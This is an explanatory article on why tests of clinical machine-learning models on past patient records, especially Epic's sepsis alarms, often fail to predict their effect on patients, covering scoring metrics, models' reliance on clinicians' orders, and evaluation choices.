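# Why tests on past patient records often fail to predict how clinical machine-learning models affect patients

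## What a test on past records measures and what a hospital needs to know

A clinical machine-learning model uses the data in a patient's hospital record to estimate something, such as the probability that the patient will develop a dangerous condition, or to suggest something, such as the next dose of a drug. Researchers have published thousands of these models. They usually judge a new one by retrospective evaluation, which means scoring it on the records of patients whose care was completed without it. For a model that predicts a condition, a good score means that it would have identified many of the patients who later developed the condition. Hospitals adopt these models so that fewer patients die or lose organ function, and a good score on past records often predicts this poorly.

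Many of the best-studied tools concern sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, close to a third of all deaths worldwide. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes the international guidelines, tells clinicians to start by taking blood cultures, measuring lactate (a marker of poor blood supply to the tissues), and giving antibiotics, ideally within an hour of recognising probable sepsis. Patients with low blood pressure also get intravenous fluid, then drugs that raise the pressure if fluid is not enough. The sickest go to an intensive care unit, where staff monitor them continuously and use machines or drugs to support failing organs.

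An early alarm should save lives if a program can recognise sepsis hours before the staff do and if earlier treatment saves lives. Both assumptions are uncertain. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign itself rates the evidence for its one-hour target as very low certainty.

### From record to model

In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe a research database of patient records from one Boston hospital. It contains measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes, with identifying details removed. The current release covers about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent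 studies of intensive-care models and found that 46% of those that developed a model used some version of this database, so a large part of the field has learned from the patients and habits of a single hospital.

To build a sepsis alarm, developers first have to decide which past patients had sepsis, and the record doesn't settle this objectively. Most now use Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition, which requires suspected infection together with organ dysfunction. In stored data, they identify suspected infection by an order for cultures and antibiotics, and organ dysfunction by a worsening organ score, so the label partly reflects what clinicians did. The developers then choose time points in each stay, often one per hour. For each one, they gather everything recorded up to then and note whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. A learning algorithm fits a formula that turns the data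 into a probability. Finally, the developers test the formula on patients they had kept aside. When those patients come from another hospital or a later period, the test is called external validation.

The sepsis alarm predicts an event, while other tools recommend a treatment, such as how much fluid to give a patient in shock over the next few hours. Predictive tools are far more common. Of the 1,378 aims that Berkhout and colleagues tallied, 403 were predicting death, 396 were predicting complications, and 49 were recommending treatment. Developers can check a prediction by looking up whether the event happened, but they often cannot check a recommendation this way, because the record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor chose, not what would have happened with the dose the tool recommended.

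### The scores

The main result of a test on past records is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a random patient with the event higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In an invented ward, a model scores two septic patients 0.30 and 0.08, and three other patients 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. Of the six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, the model orders five correctly and one incorrectly (0.08 against 0.20), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

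An alarm also needs a threshold, the score at which it goes off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the real example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model was tested on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer and 296 did not. Three standard measures can be calculated from these four counts.

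- Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, is 414 out of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, is 296 out of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event, is 414 out of 578, or 72%.

PPV matters to staff because it determines how often an alert justifies going to the bedside, and it depends heavily on how common the event is. In the ovarian test, almost half the women had cancer and PPV was 72%. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in 10,000 hypothetical patients, 4% of whom had the event, it would raise about 3,800 alerts, of which about 380 would be correct, and PPV would be 10%. In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues recommend that researchers report performance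 across the event rates a tool could plausibly encounter, and note that few do.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them have the event. AUROC does not measure calibration. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more cancers occurred than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but it puts even a woman at very high risk below any sensible threshold for extensive surgery.

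They also say that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful, and their own example supports this. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. Net benefit uses that ratio. It is the share of patients who are true positives minus one ninth of the share who are false positives. The model scores 0.44, while giving all 894 women the extensive operation without a model scores 0.43. So a model that ranks patients very well adds rather little at that threshold, because operating extensively on everyone was already a good option. Net benefit is better than AUROC for this purpose, but the ratio comes from clinicians' judgement of what the operation is worth, which the test data cannot confirm.

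### Two different quantities

The benefit of an operation or an antibiotic to a patient is its treatment effect, the difference between the patient's outcome with the treatment and the outcome the same patient would have had without it. If a woman with sepsis gets antibiotics at two o'clock and lives, nobody can observe whether she would also have lived had she gotten them at six. Researchers therefore estimate average effects over groups. If 10% of comparable patients die when treated late and 7% die when treated early, early treatment reduces mortality by an average of three percentage points.

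Treated and untreated patients in past records are often not comparable, because doctors do not assign treatment at random. They tend to treat the patients who look sickest first, and those patients are more likely to die regardless of treatment, so early treatment can appear useless or even harmful in raw records. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Analysts can adjust for factors in the record, such as blood pressure or age, but they cannot adjust directly for a patient's grey skin or a nurse's unease if nobody recorded it. The distortion that remains is called unmeasured confounding. Random assignment avoids the problem because it does not depend on how ill the patient looks.

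Treatment effects matter for predictive tools as well. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that an alert is meant to change what clinicians do, so that putting a model into use is itself an intervention on patients, with an effect to measure like that of a drug. Written out, retrospective evaluation and the hospital's decision then concern two separate quantities. Let S be the model's score and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 when the event occurs. The AUROC is

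P(S of patient i > S of patient j, given that Y = 1 for i and Y = 0 for j).

The hospital needs to know

E[Y if the tool is used] − E[Y if it is not],

where E means the average over its patients. When Y is death, a negative number is good news.

The AUROC does not measure the effect of using the tool, because both S and Y come from care given without it. Very often, Y also differs between the two expressions. Developers score a sepsis alarm on whether sepsis occurred, while the hospital wants to know about death, organ failure and days in hospital. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* adds that "used" has no meaning until someone specifies the action that an alert should trigger. "Not used" also needs a definition. The 2026 guidelines recommend that hospitals without a machine-learning model still screen acutely ill, high-risk patients with simple bedside scores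 built from signs such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate, so a new model has to do better than those scores.

### From sensitivity to deaths averted

The two quantities do have a connection, and for a sepsis alarm a rough formula shows where it runs:

deaths averted = patients × prevalence × sensitivity × share not already treated × share of alerts acted on × mortality reduction from earlier treatment.

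Each factor applies only to the patients who remain after the previous one. For example, the "share not already treated" is the share among septic patients the model flags, and the mortality reduction is the treatment effect in patients whose care the alert changes.

In an invented hospital, 400 of 10,000 admissions have sepsis, and 40 of those 400 patients die. The model's sensitivity is 60%, so it flags 240 of the 400. Clinicians have already begun treating 144 of them, which leaves 96 untreated. Staff act on half of those 96 alerts, so 48 patients get treatment earlier than they otherwise would. If earlier treatment cuts their mortality by three percentage points, the alarm averts 48 × 0.03 = 1.44 deaths. In the notation above, the effect of using the tool is −0.000144 per admission.

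A test on past records provides one number in this chain, the sensitivity. Changing the numbers one or two at a time shows roughly how much sensitivity matters.

| Invented hospital | Deaths averted per 10,000 admissions |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity 70% instead of 60% | 1.68 |
| Sensitivity 100% | 2.40 |
| Staff act on 75% of alerts instead of 50% | 2.16 |
| Earlier treatment cuts mortality by 1 point instead of 3 | 0.48 |
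| Sensitivity 50%, but 60% of flagged patients not yet treated | 1.80 |

Raising sensitivity from 60% to 70%, an improvement large enough to publish, averts another 0.24 deaths here, or about one for every 42,000 admissions. This estimate assumes that the 40 extra patients the better model catches resemble those caught at 60% sensitivity. The gain would be zero if staff were already treating all 40, and 0.6 deaths averted if staff had noticed none of them. Test scores can also favor the model that averts fewer deaths. The model in the last row of the table finds fewer septic patients but averts more deaths, because it finds the ones staff have missed.

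The formula also counts only benefits. With a specificity of 90%, the invented model raises 960 false alerts alongside its 240 correct ones, a PPV of 20%. If staff act on half of the false alerts too, 480 people without sepsis receive antibiotics and fluids they do not need. If that raised their risk of death by a hypothetical 0.3 percentage points, it would cause 1.44 deaths and exactly cancel the benefit. A harm too small for any doctor to notice in a single patient can therefore determine whether the tool helps.

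An effect of 1.44 deaths is also hard to detect, because a yearly count of 40 commonly moves up or down by about six from chance alone. A hospital could not find the effect by comparing its sepsis deaths before and after installing the alarm. Partly for this reason, many studies report process measures, meaning what staff do, such as the time to antibiotics or whether they complete a treatment checklist. These measures change sooner and more visibly, but they cover the chain only up to the point of treatment and leave the last factor, the mortality reduction, as an assumption.

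### How few models reach a test of their effect

Researchers seldom assess how a clinical prediction model affects decisions, costs or patients. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 109 articles, published between 1995 and 2020 across all fields of medicine, that each developed a prediction model. They then searched for every later paper that cited those articles. Other studies had externally validated 18 of the models (17%) after publication. Only one model had any published impact assessments. It had two, both favourable, but both had weak designs without random assignment. The researchers estimated a 1% probability that a model receives any impact assessment within ten years, with an upper confidence limit of 4%.

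Some of the untested models are nevertheless used in clinics. Arshi and colleagues also wrote to the developers and got replies about 34 of the models. Half of these, 17, had been in clinical use, typically at about five sites. Only four of the 17 had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact assessment. Developers whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, and some may have overstated the uptake, so the share of all models in use is probably below 50%. Those biases are a weaker explanation for the lack of impact studies among the models in use, although citation searches do miss papers. Commercial tools can spread in the same way. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists 28 cases where good test results did not carry over into use, including the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used American record system.

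The sample of Arshi and colleagues contained only models built with regression, the traditional statistical method, and their search ended in February 2022. The review by Berkhout and colleagues partly covers newer machine-learning methods. It includes 1,263 intensive-care studies from July 2020 to June 2024, 74% of which went no further than building a prototype. The share of studies that performed external validation rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, but the share that used a model on live patients rose only from 1% to 3%. Across the whole period, 25 studies (2%) connected a model to a working clinical environment. Five of those ran it without showing staff the results, five examined whether it was feasible to use, and 15 tested its effectiveness. None of the 25 described a model in established routine use, and none aimed to predict death, which was the most common aim among the studies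 that used only stored data.

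## Predictions that arrive after clinicians already suspect the disease

An alarm can lead to earlier treatment only for patients staff have not begun treating. Tests on past records seldom report results for those patients separately. This makes many models look more useful than they are, because a model can become accurate by using the orders clinicians write once they suspect sepsis.

### How suspicion enters the record

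In an invented example, a nurse on a surgical ward notices at 10:00 that a patient is confused and breathing fast, and she calls a doctor. The doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate measurement at 10:20 and starts antibiotics at 10:50. By 13:00, new blood results show that the patient's kidneys and clotting are failing, and he meets the Sepsis-3 definition.

His record now includes his breathing rate and blood results, along with orders that reflect what the doctor suspected. A learning algorithm uses all of these as input without distinguishing measurements from orders. Doctors mostly order cultures and antibiotics for patients who are likely to have an infection, so the orders predict sepsis well and the algorithm gives them a lot of weight. When the model runs on this patient, his score crosses the alarm threshold at 10:50, just after the antibiotic order. A retrospective evaluation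 counts this as a success with more than two hours' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis and learns nothing from the alarm.

A model can predict death in hospital well from little more than a record of what clinicians did. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals. The bills list the tests, drugs and procedures that each patient received, but not test results or vital signs. Using demographic and admission details and the first day's charges, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used the full record. For long stays, the AUROCs were 0.82 with billing data and 0.86 with the full record, and for readmission within 30 days they were 0.71 and 0.77. These gaps are only approximate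 because the two sets of models were tested on different patients, and the billing models also used information, such as age, that doesn't reflect clinicians' actions. Still, a good AUROC for hospital deaths doesn't prove that a model has found something in the patient's physiology that the staff overlooked.

The absence of a test can also help predict the diagnosis. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) studied emergency patients in Boston. In the group used to build its models, 51% of the patients without sepsis never had a lactate measurement, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A rule that flagged everyone with a lactate measurement and ignored the result would therefore have a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 51% and an AUROC of 0.75. The paper's model based on age, sex and vital signs scored 0.78 on the same patients.

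Prasad and colleagues also quote the developers of another sepsis model, who replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this improved performance. Higher lactate is more dangerous, so the model receives an impossibly healthy result for anyone whose doctor did not order the test. Prasad and colleagues worry that this could create an "awareness deadlock", in which nobody suspects sepsis, so nobody orders the test, the score stays low, and the low score reassures the staff. If this happened, the alarm would be worse than no alarm, but they present it as a theoretical risk and did not document a case.

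Their alternative model used only what staff record for nearly every patient on arrival. It had an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients, and a version that added three yes/no questions and a note of any major chronic illness reached 0.83. The model with the −9,999 values had a published AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. The patient groups differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a developer who chose by AUROC would pick the model least able to help patients whom clinicians do not yet suspect of having the disease.

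### Labels built from clinicians' actions

Orders for cultures and antibiotics also help determine which patients count as septic, because the Sepsis-3 label depends on them. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes a typical version in which software looks for this pair of orders, then for a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score between 48 hours before and 24 hours after them.

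If a patient dies of sepsis that nobody recognised, her record lacks the paired orders for a culture and an antibiotic, so the software labels her as not septic. If a model flagged her, the test counts that as a false alarm. A patient with heart failure who got antibiotics as a precaution may count as septic because his organ score rose. Some versions of the definition also date the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotic, so when a doctor is slow to order them, the model's warning time looks longer.

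ESM v1 had a more direct version of this problem. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. According to Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate it, Epic counted patients as septic if hospitals had billed for sepsis, and set the onset at the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he points out that this trains a model to find the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders.

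### The first Epic model at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested ESM v1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). Their definition of sepsis combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes, and the codes counted only if the patient also had abnormal vital signs or blood counts and a failing organ. Using scores from before onset, they found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 septic patients (67%). Sepsis occurred in 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts (the PPV).

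The researchers also checked how many of the septic patients the model caught had been missed by staff. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model flagged 843 septic patients, 183 of whom had not received antibiotics before sepsis or within three hours after it. So at least 22% of the correctly flagged patients were still untreated when the alert fired, compared with the 40% assumed for the invented hospital in the deaths-averted formula. The true share was probably higher, since some of the other 660 may have received antibiotics after the alert but within the three hours. The hospital would have had 38 flagged hospitalisations, with or without sepsis, for each of the 183.

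Epic disputed the study. As Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the study's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In live use, according to Epic, the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. In a statement to TechTarget, the company said that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

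The point about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold would have triggered alerts in fewer than 18% of hospitalisations, but it would also have missed more than 67% of septic patients. It could not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic's reading of the 183 patients is fair, because an alert could do the most good for them. Whether that benefit justifies the other alerts depends on how much earlier treatment would have helped these patients, which neither side had measured.

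The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from testing the model against different definitions, though the study could not separate this effect from differences between hospitals.

### Three cut-offs, three questions

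Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the timing directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest ESM v1 score up to a cut-off time, and they ran the analysis with three different cut-offs. They treated orders for lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as signs that clinicians had begun to act.

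| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | Does the score at any time separate patients who had sepsis from the others? |
| Only those before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | Does it do so before the formal definition applies? |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | Does it do so before staff have visibly acted? |

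An AUROC of 0.87 over the whole stay is useful for finding last year's septic patients for a quality report, but it is a poor measure of early warning because many of the scores come after the diagnosis. The second cut-off is the usual one in research, but it is too late because clinicians don't wait for a patient to meet the formal definition before they treat. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one of the orders came before the criteria were met. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before, the median culture order 46 minutes and the median lactate order 43 minutes. At the third cut-off, which comes closest to what a hospital hopes to get from an alarm, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

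The model's use of orders does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves less information of every kind, with a median of 22 orders in the record instead of 79. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The drop for ESM v1 was 0.06 larger, which is a rough indication of how much it relied on orders. Prediction is harder before anyone has acted, and a hospital should expect any sepsis model to do worse then.

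The third cut-off is also rather strict. The first order in 47% of septic hospitalisations was for lactate, which is a test rather than a treatment, and an alert that fires between that order and the antibiotics could still speed up the antibiotics. ESM v1 also did poorly on a more generous test, with an AUROC of 0.55 when the researchers included all scores before the first order for antibiotics or fluids. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded by citing hospitals that had reported lower mortality and faster antibiotics with the model. Those reports are a different kind of evidence and may be confounded.

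### Why a check for future data does not catch this

Kamran and colleagues call the problem "label leakage", but machine-learning researchers usually use "leakage" to mean that a model was given information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction. For example, a model that predicts at admission should not have access to the discharge diagnosis or the length of stay. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting this kind of leakage, reports a case in which leaky variables raised a model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.242 to 0.444. That measure combines sensitivity with PPV, and it rises when the event is more common. Developers know how to prevent ordinary leakage, which they do by reconstructing what was visible in the record at each moment and giving the model nothing else.

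The surgical patient's antibiotic order would pass that check because the model used it at 10:50, when the doctor entered it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, treat this as a separate problem. The information is legitimate and predicts sepsis, but a model that depends on it cannot be expected to work before the doctor suspects sepsis. External validation won't reveal the dependence if doctors at the second hospital order the same tests for the same reasons.

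They split an alarm's warning time into two parts:

time from alert to sepsis = (time from alert to recognition) + (time from recognition to sepsis).

For the surgical patient, the alert came at 10:50, 130 minutes before he met the definition at 13:00. The first order, taken as the time of recognition, came at 10:20, which was 30 minutes before the alert and 160 minutes before he met the definition. The warning time is therefore −30 + 160 = 130 minutes. Only the first term measures a head start over the staff, and here it is negative. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have a perfect AUROC even if all its alerts come too late. Suppose a doctor becomes concerned about exactly those patients who will later have the disease and orders a test for each of them. A model that flags every patient with a test order then has an AUROC of 1 and a positive warning time, but it never flags anyone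 before the doctor does.

Deleting the orders from the model's inputs does not fully solve this problem, because a worried nurse also measures blood pressure more often. No entry in the record marks exactly when suspicion began. Clinical notes are closest to what the clinician thought, but staff often write them late. Orders have precise times, but some are placed under a routine protocol, whether or not anyone suspects the disease. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing one marker of suspicion in advance and repeating the analysis with others. They also warn against treating the difference in results between two cut-offs as the contribution of clinical judgement, because changing the cut-off also changes which patients and time spans are compared.

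A model that draws on clinicians' suspicions can still be useful, for instance to rank patients by risk once tests are under way. But it is dangerous to move the model to an earlier stage of care, or to an understaffed ward where doctors are slow to order tests, because it has the least information in these settings, where patients most need the alarm.

### The second Epic model

Epic released ESM v2 in 2022 and changed most of what critics had objected to. ESM v1 was a regression with the same weights at every hospital. ESM v2 combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Its training label defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents showing that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

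*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) prospectively tested ESM v2 at four American health systems, including Michigan. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, in the months after each system had switched its live alerts to ESM v2. The researchers first scored the model's predictions up to the time when patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They then moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came first.

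| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before first order | Median warning before Sepsis-3 | Median warning before first order | Septic encounters excluded in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours | 9.8% |
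| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 20.0% |

The loss of 0.01 to 0.03 is much smaller than ESM v1's, but it is only limited evidence that ESM v2 can predict sepsis before clinicians suspect it. A patient cannot meet Sepsis-3 without cultures and antibiotics, so the two cut-offs often lie close together. At three of the four systems, the median warning time shrank by an hour or less. Stronger evidence is that ESM v2 had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before any of the three orders, which is far above chance. It also beat ESM v1 on the same patients, for whom the older model was still running in the background. That comparison somewhat favours ESM v2, because the hospitals had trained it on their own data and on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to test it. Even so, the main criticism of ESM v1, that it could not rank patients until clinicians had acted, does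 not hold for ESM v2 at these hospitals. The criticism still matters in practice because more than 100 organisations were still using ESM v1 in August 2025.

The warning times cover only the septic patients whom the model flagged. For this analysis, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients. The warning times also vary a lot between patients. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than the first order.

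On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available yet, because the scores are unreliable without one. This excluded patients who met Sepsis-3 in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan they were 30.1% of all septic encounters, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest corresponds to about 42% of the total. At Emory, the same sensitivity corresponds to about 54%. The clinical loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most of these patients must have had cultures or antibiotics almost on arrival to meet the definition so early, so staff had already noticed them. But the exclusion also shows that ESM v2 still depends on a blood test that somebody has to order.

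Clinicians could also see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can cause the patient to be counted as a Sepsis-3 case, so the alert can help make its own prediction correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which counts against a large effect. But all four systems had used ESM v1 alerts before, so the earlier rates were subject to the same influence.

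In a silent deployment, clinicians don't see the model's scores, so its alerts cannot influence the sepsis label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran ESM v2 this way on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. Alerts that influenced the label therefore cannot be the main reason for the good results elsewhere.

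The same study provides weaker evidence than it claims that the model holds up before clinicians recognise sepsis. It found no loss for Sepsis-3 when it removed all scores after the order for cultures or antibiotics, but it had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotic, so this cut-off could remove very little. When it cut instead at the first lactate order, which was often the first thing that doctors at Michigan ordered, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that fall may come from a change in the patients compared. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would make sense if the analysis now contained a larger share of septic patients and fewer who were obviously well. An AUROC of 0.75 is still useful, but it is a good deal lower than the headline figure.

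None of these cut-offs can account for sepsis that staff never treated. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their Sepsis-3 label leaves out patients who did not eventually get cultures and antibiotics. Yang and colleagues propose having clinicians review a sample of records as they stood at a given hour and judge whether something had visibly gone wrong. The reviewers would not know what the staff did next or how the patient fared. The method has not yet been tried on real patients, and it would take a lot of expert time. But it could identify septic patients whom the staff overlooked, so that an alarm for one of them would no longer count as a false positive.

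## How scoring rules and the choice of test cases flatter an alarm

A monitoring model scores the same patient repeatedly. ESM v2 issues a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets 672 scores. Before evaluators can calculate an AUROC or a PPV, they have to decide which scores count and what outcome to compare each one with. These choices can change the result as much as switching models would.

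### One score per stay or every score

Evaluators typically judge a sepsis alarm once per hospital stay, using data from a set window before sepsis began, as Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) note in *Transforming sepsis management*. In one version, evaluators take the alarm's highest score for each septic patient in the eight hours before onset, and its highest score for every other patient over the whole stay.

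In an invented example, a woman has an operation on Monday. Her score crosses the alarm threshold at 09:00 on Tuesday, when she is feverish but has no infection, and again at 13:00 on Thursday. She develops sepsis at 15:00 on Thursday. Per-stay scoring uses only her scores from the eight hours before the sepsis began, 07:00 to 15:00 on Thursday. One of those scores is above the threshold, so her stay counts as a success and Tuesday's false alarm is ignored. The nurse who responded on Tuesday could not have known which hours would count, because that depends on when the sepsis began.

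In per-prediction scoring, the evaluator takes each score in the order staff would see it and checks whether sepsis begins within a fixed time afterwards, such as eight hours. Tuesday's alarm now counts as false and Thursday's as correct. Per-stay scoring shows whether the model ever flags septic patients in time, while per-prediction scoring shows how likely sepsis is when the alarm goes off, which is what the person responding needs to know.

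In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues applied both methods to the same patients. Their data covered 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston between August and October 2024, while ESM v2 was running silently there. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%).

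The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when scored per stay. At a threshold of 25 out of 100, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, its sensitivity was 62%, its specificity 87.6% and its PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one. The median warning time for the septic patients it flagged was two hours. The researchers also excluded 119 hospitalisations in which sepsis had begun by the first score. Counting those as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 56%.

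The per-prediction analysis started two hours after each patient's admission. Every hour, the researchers took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

Tuttle and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the unequal time spans in per-stay scoring. A patient without sepsis counts against the model if the score is high at any time during the stay, but at Tufts these patients' median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. More than half of the patients without sepsis therefore had less time to set off a false alarm than the eight hours in which a patient with sepsis could set off a correct one. Per-stay scoring also ignored the days of scores that patients with sepsis had before and after those eight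 hours.

The fall to 0.62 is unusually large, though, and per-prediction scoring does not by itself make a good model look poor. In the four-system validation of ESM v2, per-prediction AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, not far below the per-stay figures. Tuttle and colleagues cite another validation, of a locally trained version, that found AUROCs of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction with the same eight-hour horizon as theirs.

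Two features of the Tufts study may explain the difference. It tested the general version of ESM v2, which Epic had not retrained on Tufts patients. The researchers also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results. This method compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so the model cannot raise its AUROC by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common (72% of the cases began within 12 hours). Because the study is a preprint from a single hospital system, its comparison of the two methods is more informative than its exact figure for the model.

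The ratio of 24 false alerts to one true alert also overstates how often staff would be interrupted. If a patient's score stays above the threshold for six hours and the patient doesn't develop sepsis, the analysis counts six or more false alerts, while a hospital might show staff only one.

### What muting does to later alerts

Many hospitals let clinicians mute an alarm for some hours to limit alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because alarms are frequent. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing the model for eight hours after each alert. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

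In an invented example, a man's score crosses the threshold at 08:00 and stays high, and he develops sepsis at 17:00. The 08:00 alert counts as false under an eight-hour horizon because it came nine hours ahead. Muting then silences the alarm until 16:00, only an hour before the sepsis begins, and blocks the alerts between 09:00 and 16:00 that would have counted as correct. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that this pattern is common, because patients who develop sepsis often set off false alerts early. If so, muting mainly silences the alarm for patients who will need it later.

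The AUROC of 0.53 probably understates how well the model would perform in live use. The simulation muted the model after every alert, whereas a clinician would normally mute it only after judging that the patient did not have sepsis. A doctor who examines a patient because of an alert may also watch that patient more closely afterward, which AUROC does not measure. Even so, a hospital that plans to allow muting should test the alerts that would remain, because those are the ones its staff will see.

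### How prevalence determines PPV

The ovarian example showed that PPV falls with prevalence, the share of cases in which the event occurs, and a short derivation gives the exact relation. The share of all hospitalisations with a correct alert is sensitivity × prevalence. The share with a false alert is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

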